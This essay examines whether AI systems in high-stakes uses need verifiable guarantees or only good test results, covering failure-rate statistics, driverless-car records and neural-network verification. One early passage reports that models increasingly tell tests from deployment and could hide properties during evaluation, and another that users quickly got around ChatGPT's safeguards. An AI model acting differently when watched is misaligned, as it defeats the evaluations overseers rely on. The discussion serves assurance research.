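# Whether AI systems in consequential uses need verifiable guarantees or only good performance

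## What the question asks and how the argument runs

AI systems now help to decide who gets a loan, which trades a bank makes, how much of a drug a patient receives and how a power grid balances its load. Most are built with machine learning, in which a training procedure fits the system to examples instead of people writing its rules by hand. Developers usually cannot tell from inspecting the finished system what it will do in a new case, so they test it. Computer scientists, safety engineers and regulators disagree about whether good test results, followed by close monitoring in use, are enough to justify such uses, or whether the developer should first supply a guarantee that others can check. The disagreement is older than machine learning. Alan Turing asked in 1949 how anyone could make sure that a program was right, and Galois, a company that researches how to prove software correct,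 treats that as the founding question of its field.

In an invented case, an insulin pump contains a neural network that reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and sets the next dose. Too much insulin can push blood sugar so low that the patient loses consciousness or dies. The manufacturer has run 10,000 tests of the network, each simulating a day in a patient's life, and glucose never fell below 54 milligrams per decilitre, a level that doctors treat as dangerous. A medical regulator must now decide whether patients may wear the pump.

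### Four claims behind one clean record

A record like this makes it easy to confuse four claims: that nobody saw a failure, that the system passed the test suite, that it will work as intended in use, and that it cannot fail.

"Nobody saw a failure" is a statement about the past, and partly about the observers. It stays true even if the simulator miscalculated glucose in some runs, or if the script that marks each run as pass or fail missed a dip between two readings. Engineers call that script the test oracle, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists its correctness among the conditions for drawing any statistical conclusion from tests. "The pump passed the test suite" is a slightly stronger claim, because it means that the pump's doses kept glucose above the line on those 10,000 days, but it is still a claim about only those days.

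The claim "It will behave in use" covers days that nobody has simulated. Galois uses insulin dosing to show how the evidence for such a claim can fall short. A test suite could cover the full range of glucose and insulin readings and still miss some of the bodily states behind them, because both readings are also affected by meals, exercise and hormones. The gap between testing and use is wider for general-purpose systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

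Another difficulty is that, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains that this matters because a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. This worry hardly applies to a small dosing network, but it might apply to a language model with authority to approve payments.

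The claim that the pump cannot fail covers every day on which it could be used. No number of tests can establish a claim that broad, because another untested day always remains. A proof could establish it, but only for a mathematical description of the pump and its patient, which is an important limitation.

### The terms, applied to the pump

*Performance* is how well a system does on measured cases. In this example, it is the share of time the pump keeps glucose in the healthy range over the simulated days. Because a performance figure depends on the cases measured, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards institute's risk-management framework, advises developers to pair every accuracy figure with a clearly defined, realistic test set and details of the test method.

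A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Two candidates for the pump are "the dose never exceeds a ceiling computed from the patient's weight and latest reading" and "the patient's glucose never falls below 54". The first concerns only the network's output, but checking the second also requires a model of how the patient's body responds. Both are easy to write down, but many specifications are not. Galois gives the example of a vision system that must never mistake a stop sign for a tree. Someone would have to define, in terms of pixel values, what makes an image a stop sign, and people turn to machine learning because they have no such definition.

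The *operating conditions* are the range of inputs, users and surroundings for which someone approves the system. For the pump, the approved users might be adults who are not pregnant and whose sensor reads within a stated error. Engineers call it *distribution shift* when the patients who wear the pump differ from the simulated ones, for example because they are younger or exercise harder.

*Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that the specification and the system suit the real purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) puts these as two questions, "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" A pump that never exceeds its dose ceiling passes verification against that rule. If the ceiling is too high for a patient who has just run ten kilometres,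 validation should catch it. *Formal verification* is verification by mathematical proof, which a computer usually checks. The proof can then serve as a *certificate*, which is hard to produce but easy to check. This makes a claim *verifiable* in the sense that matters to the official, because a person who does not trust the manufacturer can check it.

The meanings of terms like "validation" and "verification" vary between sources. Galois describes ordinary testing as the common way to "validate" a model. Song and colleagues state that they do not claim their own definitions are better than others. In a draft on AI measurement, NIST was still asking for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

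A *guarantee* is a justified claim that, under stated assumptions, a specification holds for every case in a stated range or fails with at most a stated probability. An absolute guarantee for the pump would be that the dose stays under the ceiling for every reading within the operating conditions. A probabilistic one would be that, on a day drawn at random from those conditions, the chance of glucose falling below 54 is at most one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues accept both kinds. They even accept an estimate of the upper bound, provided it converges as computing effort grows. Tests, as well as mathematical proofs, can therefore support a guarantee. Enough tests, drawn in the right way, can support a probabilistic guarantee, but they can support an absolute one only where the range is small enough to test every case.

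Guarantees and performance records both rest on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without its test driver intervening. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate holds only while driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, it no longer applies, even though the car hasn't changed.

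Proofs have the same weakness. Song and colleagues write that formal verification provides a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". Dalrymple and colleagues calculate what happens when one of those assumptions is slightly doubtful. If a proof covers n steps, and the model of the world behind it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even a correct proof about the model therefore gives only a probabilistic guarantee about the patient. The pump takes 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year. If ε is one in a million, the lower bound is about 99.97 per cent for a single day and about 90 per cent for a whole year.

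*Assurance* is all the evidence and argument that justifies confidence in a claim about a system, including design reviews, tests, proofs and field data. Developers in some industries set it out in a written safety case. Much successful work on making AI more reliable is not assurance in Bloomfield and Rushby's strict sense, because it does not justify a claim that failures will stay below some bound.

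*Monitoring* means observing the deployed system to detect failures or changes and act on them. For the pump, it would include a bedside alarm and a team at the manufacturer that watches the rate of low readings across all patients and can recall the device. The alarm may prevent an injury, while the team mostly learns from injuries that have already happened.

### The argument in five premises

The case for requiring guarantees runs as follows.

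1. In these uses, some failures are severe, irreversible or unjust to the person harmed.
2. Good test results do not show that such failures are rare enough.
3. Guarantees can show it.
4. Monitoring after deployment cannot make up the difference at an acceptable cost.
5. Whoever deploys a system bears the burden of proving it safe enough, as with aircraft and medicines.

Conclusion: deployment in these uses should depend on a guarantee.

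The phrase "rare enough" means nothing until someone specifies a number. If the official can tolerate a dangerous low on one patient-day in a thousand, 10,000 representative days without one are strong evidence that lows are rare enough, but they are very little evidence if the target is one in a million. The premise about test results may therefore be false for one use and true for another, even with the same test record.

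The word "unjust" raises a separate difficulty. A bank whose model wrongly refuses only a few applicants has still wronged each of them, and a lower error rate doesn't explain to any of them why they were refused. People harmed in this way may need a reason or a chance to appeal, and a limit on how often the model errs provides neither.

The word "guarantee" must also keep one meaning from the third premise to the conclusion, but its meaning easily shifts. A proof that the dose never exceeds its ceiling looks attainable. The severity of the harm, however, gives the official reason to want a guarantee that patients will not lose consciousness, which is far harder to provide. An advocate who shows that the first guarantee is possible would not be justified in concluding that deployment should wait for the second. If nobody can provide the relevant guarantee, requiring it before deployment amounts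 to a ban. Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models.

The burden of proof determines what happens when there isn't enough evidence to decide. Without it, the other premises show only that nobody knows whether the pump is safe enough, and a doctor whose patients are already having dangerous lows on their present treatment could reply that waiting also does harm.

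### Three positions

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, hold that guarantees are required. Their programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, would give each system a quantitative safety guarantee that outsiders can audit. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they argue, developers should have to demonstrate safety as the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices do, and experimental tests alone would not be enough. They draw a parallel with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before a deeper theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Russell made the same demand at a US Senate forum, asking that developers "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release. The acceptable risk need not be zero. Koch reports in *The men who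 made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell points to nuclear power, where society accepts a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, comes closest among prominent researchers to holding that performance with monitoring is sufficient. In remarks reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun expects AI to become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement", and grants that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people along the way. LeCun was answering predictions of human extinction, so applying the view to medical devices or credit is an extrapolation. LeCun also supports testing, and in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* calls it stupid to put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet. Applied to the pump, though, the view amounts to rejecting the premise about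 monitoring, because it implies that experience in service would supply what the tests left out and that the harm along the way would be acceptable.

Both sides cite airliners as a precedent, and Bloomfield and Rushby's account partly supports each. Certification relies on close examination of the design as well as on tests. After an aircraft enters service, investigators examine every incident and regulators order corrections. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, for example.

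Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance proportionate to the stakes. They attach rough failure rates to four grades of assurance: one in a thousand for weak, one in a million for modest, one in a billion for strong, and one in a trillion for the exceptional grade that a threat to human existence might call for. They call these allocations speculative. At modest stakes, operating experience and statistical tests can provide much of the evidence, with some analysis to support their assumptions. As the stakes rise, formal analysis has to become the main source of evidence.

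Others scale the required assurance by different measures. Galois would ask how bad an error could be, how fully the test cases represent the world, and whether similar inputs yield similar outputs. By these criteria, tests suffice for film recommendations but not for driving. Seth and Sankarapu consider the type of claim being made, and find that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims about bias or specified robustness but not for claims that a system has no hidden objectives. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, base their argument on how societies license surgeons without a theory of their cognition. They would authorise an AI system separately for each use, on condition that outsiders can check it, someone monitors it and answers for it, the people affected can contest it, and an authority can withdraw it.

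Requiring guarantees and scaling assurance to the stakes are less different than they sound. Dalrymple and colleagues demand guarantees only above a threshold, and Russell, in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, asks governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. The main disagreement is about the highest-stakes uses and which part of the system the guarantee should cover. Dalrymple and colleagues think guarantees for systems that contain powerful AI are a feasible research goal. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. They would trust the network as little as possible and rely on simpler, conventionally engineered components to guard it. In the pump, that might mean a few lines of ordinary code that cut off any dose above the ceiling.

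## What good test results show about rare failures

According to the second premise, good test results do not show that severe failures are rare enough. Part of this can be settled by calculating how many tests a system must pass without a failure to show that its failure rate is below a given level. The rest depends on whether the tests resemble real use, which is much harder to establish.

### The rule of three

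Suppose the insulin pump lets glucose fall below 54 on some unknown fraction p of days, and that each simulated day is an independent draw from the days on which patients will wear it. One day passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, so n days in a row do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

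(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n independent cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The pump's 10,000 clean days therefore give a bound of 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record is also compatible with a pump that causes three dangerous lows a day among 10,000 wearers. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean days, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million. A single failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the manufacturer would need over 50% more tests to support the same claim.

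The rate usually quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion hours of operation. Showing that rate by testing alone takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine.

### Safety-critical software and driverless cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) argued that testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. It considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

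Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, however, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures rarely, and fixing each one improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

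The other way to avoid testing for rare failures directly is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Butler and Finelli point out that measuring these joint failures directly would take the same impossible amount of testing.

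They do allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The pump may qualify, since it acts only every five minutes. If a computer can simulate a patient's day in one second, it can simulate 3 million days in 35 days, enough for the manufacturer to support a claim of one in a million. But the claim would be about simulated patients, and more runs of the same simulator cannot show that real bodies respond as it predicts.

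Littlewood and Strigini derive that, for an observer who knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer can therefore give the system only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

Other evidence, such as a developer's success with earlier products, can improve those odds, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it helps less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success in the next project is 11/12. An observer who finishes a thousand-hour test with a median expectation of a million failure-free hours must essentially have believed in the million hours before the test began.

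*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to cars. The US death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they did no worse, autonomous cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars did no worse on that measure. A test programme of that length would provide very little evidence about deaths.

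### What a large fleet can show

These calculations concern small numbers of machines under test, and a defender of performance evidence can reply that successful products are used much more widely. Thousands of copies in daily use can accumulate more operating time in months than a laboratory could in a century. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such use has shown some complex products to be extremely reliable. Their example is the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990.

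Driverless taxis now provide the best evidence for this reply. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It uses police records to estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Compared with that estimate, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58) and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury (about 180 instead of 1,020).

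Waymo has an interest in these figures, but an independent study also found that its cars had fewer crashes than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Companies must report even trivial contacts, which human drivers often don't report, so the researchers judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06 (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although the two analyses define and count crashes differently.

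More miles of driving have made the results for cyclists clearer. Over 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so their data were compatible with anything from 62 per cent fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo's larger record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65. The methods differ, but the larger record is fairly clear evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers do.

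Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. In the independent study, Waymo had no fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and human drivers would have been expected to have about one. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo's true rate could still be higher than the human rate in those areas, which was about 2.2. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to detect a statistically significant difference. Its published comparisons also leave out freeways, where it has driven relatively little.

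Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which probably explains some of the reduction in injuries but not most of it. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 per cent rarer.

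The second premise therefore looks false for Waymo when it comes to injuries on city streets. Its record is good enough to show that injury crashes are much rarer than with human drivers, which is a reasonable standard, though not the only one. But Waymo had to put cars on the road to obtain that record. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many autonomous vehicles were already in use. Waymo bases its decision to release a new version on a safety case, not on crash data. It later uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

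### When the count misleads

The figure 3/n depends on the cases being independent and resembling those in real use, and on the system staying the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends the RAND conclusion but makes explicit its assumption that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Real deployments often violate these conditions, usually in ways that make the record look better than it is.

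Even in a large test suite, the results may not be independent. Suppose the pump's 10,000 simulated days come from 100 virtual patients, each followed for 100 days, and the danger lies in a rare physiology that makes insulin act too strongly. After the first day with each patient, the other 99 add almost no information about this danger. The useful sample is therefore closer to 100, and the bound on the share of patients at risk is about 3 per cent. Cars in a fleet have a similar problem, because those with the same software have the same defects. A thousand cars could all fail on the same afternoon if they met the same unexpected road layout, and years of scattered minor crashes would not reveal that risk.

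Distribution shift can make test results more misleading than a small sample does. Suppose the pump fails on 1 per cent of the days when its wearer runs a long distance, and never otherwise. If one simulated day in 1,000 includes such a run, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000, and 10,000 tests will probably find nothing. Among members of a running club who run that far every other day, the same pump fails on one day in 200, which is 500 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment into a figure for another. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record there is little evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

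After a system is updated, its earlier record may no longer apply. On a strict view, a modified system is a new system, and its record starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini come close to this view for safety-critical software, because a faulty fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the program for a long time afterwards. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its software releases, because separating them would leave too little data for each.

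A full reset seems too severe in Waymo's case. Earlier studies found crash rates 64 and 55 per cent below those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 68 per cent below, and they take the similarity as a sign that the company has maintained its safety level while the technology developed. This record is good evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about next month's release. A serious new defect could injure people before it visibly changed a total built up over 271 million miles.

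The count also misleads when a model can tell a test from real use, or when people look for the failing input on purpose. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. Mihail Kirov, an engineer who took part in a 2024 audit of PHP's core, writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that the flaws affect every version released since 2012. PHP is conventional software, not machine learning, but few products of any kind have been heavily used for longer.

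That record accurately reflected how PHP handles ordinary traffic. Visitors to a website almost never send the unusual input that triggers such a flaw, so the failure rate in normal use can stay close to zero for fourteen years. An attacker who knows the input can send it every time. Security against attackers therefore depends on whether a failing input exists and how much effort it takes to find, and the rule of three doesn't measure either.

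The maintainers did have some warning. Kirov's team had reported two problems in the same part of the code in 2024 and classified one of them as only a crash. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the PHP Foundation says that nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take control of a server, and that the developers feared a fix would break other software, so work on it repeatedly stalled. In 2026 three teams independently turned the defect into a working attack within six weeks. Kirov attributes this to a fall in the cost of examining the code, which had not changed. If he is right, many old, reassuring records have recently become weaker evidence, because attackers can now afford searches that used to be too expensive. Developers can run the same searches first, and a determined search that finds nothing is better evidence than years of ordinary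 traffic. But it doesn't establish a failure rate, because the next attacker may look somewhere else.

### The failure rates that tests can establish

When the assumptions hold, the rule of three gives how long a test with no failures must run to support a given limit on the failure rate. The table gives these test lengths for limits on failures per hour of operation, for one copy of a system and for many running at once.

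| Tolerable failure rate | Clean hours needed | One copy | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years | 34 years |

A developer with a hundred copies can therefore establish a rate of about one failure in 100,000 hours before release. Establishing a rate of one in 10 million hours takes a fleet of thousands, which usually means that customers and bystanders are part of the test. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below one in 10 million hours "ultrareliability" and consider them impossible to measure for real-time systems. For a slow device such as the pump, simulation can make much lower failure rates measurable,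 provided there is independent evidence that the simulator is accurate.

For systems that handle separate cases, such as scans or loan applications, the work of checking answers more often limits testing. Three thousand cases without an error support an upper bound of one error in 1,000, and 30,000 support one in 10,000, but somebody has to establish the right answer for each case. That is practical for many uses. Whether the bound is good enough depends on how many decisions the system makes as well as how serious its errors are. A system that makes a million decisions a day with an error rate of one in 10,000 makes 100 errors a day.

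Bloomfield and Rushby judge that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond "everyday risks". That is about right for evidence gathered before release, but it understates the evidence a large, stable fleet can provide afterwards. The second premise is true where the tolerable rate is below about one failure in 10 million hours, where an adversary can choose the inputs, or where the system or its surroundings change faster than failure-free cases accumulate. For more common failures in stable conditions, a sufficiently large and representative test can itself provide the probabilistic guarantee that the argument requires.

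## What can be proved about a trained neural network

The argument relies on its third premise, that guarantees can show what test results cannot, when failures are too rare for tests to measure. The most direct guarantee would be a proof about the trained network itself. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, even when its behaviour is hard to predict. Each unit multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. In the networks below, this function is usually the *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

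A test runs this arithmetic on a single input. A *verifier*, a program for proving properties of networks, runs it on a range of inputs at once and calculates limits that the output cannot cross.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. It has two ReLU units and one output, a score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

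score = 2·h1 − h2 + 0.4

The property to prove is that the score is never negative.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, calculates the smallest and largest possible value of each unit in turn. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest when both inputs are 0.4 and largest when they are 0.6 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.4. In the same way, h2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The score is lowest when h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.5, which gives 2 × 0 − 0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the proof fails.

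But the property is true, and the lowest score in the region is 0.1. The calculation came out too low because it combined an h1 of 0, which occurs only when x1 is 0.4, with an h2 of 0.5, which occurs only when x1 is 0.6. Such impossible combinations distort the result less in a smaller region, so the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

| Region | h1 | h2 | Lower bound on score |
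|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 |
| x2 up to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| x2 from 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.1 |
| x2 from 0.3, x1 up to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |
| x2 from 0.3, x1 from 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 |

The lower half passes. The upper half fails, but when it is split again, both pieces pass. These three pieces cover the whole region, so no input in it gets a negative score. Computer scientists call this method *branch and bound*.

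Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. In this region neither ReLU receives a negative input, so the network simplifies to x1 − 3·x2 + 0.9. A verifier that carries such formulas forward, instead of separate intervals, finds the true minimum of 0.1 in one step. When a ReLU's input could have either sign, the verifier encloses the ReLU's bent graph between two straight lines and carries those forward. This gives looser bounds, so the verifier may still have to split.

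### Why exact answers can take so long

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property. An unsound verifier can let a bad network into use. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves a property or finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, since they can leave a true property unproved, which can keep a good network out of use.

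For ReLU networks, a verifier can achieve completeness by splitting on each ReLU, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. Once the verifier has fixed the case for every ReLU, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods find its minimum exactly. But the number of cases doubles with each ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

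Good verifiers skip most of these cases, but probably none can do so for every network, because a fast exact verifier could be used to solve *3-SAT*, a standard hard problem. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not-b or c". If true is 1 and false is 0, that clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the others. With one such unit for each clause, their outputs add up to zero exactly when every clause holds.

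Inputs between 0 and 1 could also bring the total to zero, so the network needs a second output to detect them. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, because it is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A proof that no input brings both outputs to zero therefore proves that the formula has no solution. 3-SAT and the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has a failing input are both *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long on the hardest cases.

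This result concerns the worst cases, and many practical questions are much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The worst-case result still matters for what outsiders can check. Anyone can confirm a failing input by running the network on it, but a proof that no such input exists may be as long as the list of cases the verifier had to examine.

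### From aircraft advisories to image classifiers

The field's historical test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. One desired property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

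Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked such properties with an algorithm that splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only when it must. They could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, though some checks took days and a few never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample here is an input for which the network gives a forbidden score or advisory, which need not lead to a collision.

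The annual competition, VNN-COMP, now covers far more than aircraft. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 questions, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable in a simplified model | 80 of 80 |
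| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories obey rules over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Settings break no grid limit by more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives tiny changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
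| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

Researchers choose the questions to challenge verifiers and often remove the easy ones, so the overall figure of 94 per cent does not estimate how often verification succeeds in practice. The table shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner answered every question about a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 unanswered about vision transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

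Proofs about images cover much less than proofs about ACAS Xu. An ACAS Xu property covers every position and speed in a stated range, while an image property covers only tiny changes to one photograph, so each photograph needs its own proof. Developers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change up to a given size alters the label. For a photograph that nobody has checked, this share is a performance figure and not a guarantee.

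Training a network to make proofs about it easier can also make it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, contributed classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of them, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, labelled 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly and was proved to label 66 per cent correctly under any such change. For another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way label more than 95 per cent of unaltered images correctly. A hospital that insisted on this kind of proof might accept many more everyday errors in return for protection against small alterations that rarely occur without an attacker.

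### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it. In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect result. The worst, Agate, gave 955, partly because a last-minute bug garbled its counterexamples. A bad counterexample does little harm, since the organisers can catch it by running the network on it. False proofs are more dangerous, and they are harder to catch because the organisers can usually refute one only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

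The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions in a competition where no other verifier managed more than 123. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, which is some reason to doubt these proofs. But the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof, because the researchers who proposed the transformer questions had already removed most cases with a known counterexample.

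The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors and answered almost as many questions as the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. At present the main reason to trust its proofs is its record on benchmarks, which is the same kind of evidence the proofs were meant to replace. Verifiers could avoid relying on benchmarks in this way by writing out each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring this as a longer-term goal.

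Even a correct proof may not hold exactly for the network in use, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds numbers. An output proved to be at least zero could come out slightly below zero, and in borderline cases the result may depend on the hardware.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* replaces the network's single answer with a vote. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far an input can move before the result of the vote can change, without analysing the network's arithmetic.

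Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the winning answer appears with probability at least p. If someone alters the input by a distance d, the noisy copies of the altered input still largely overlap with those of the original. In the worst case, the probability of the winning answer falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

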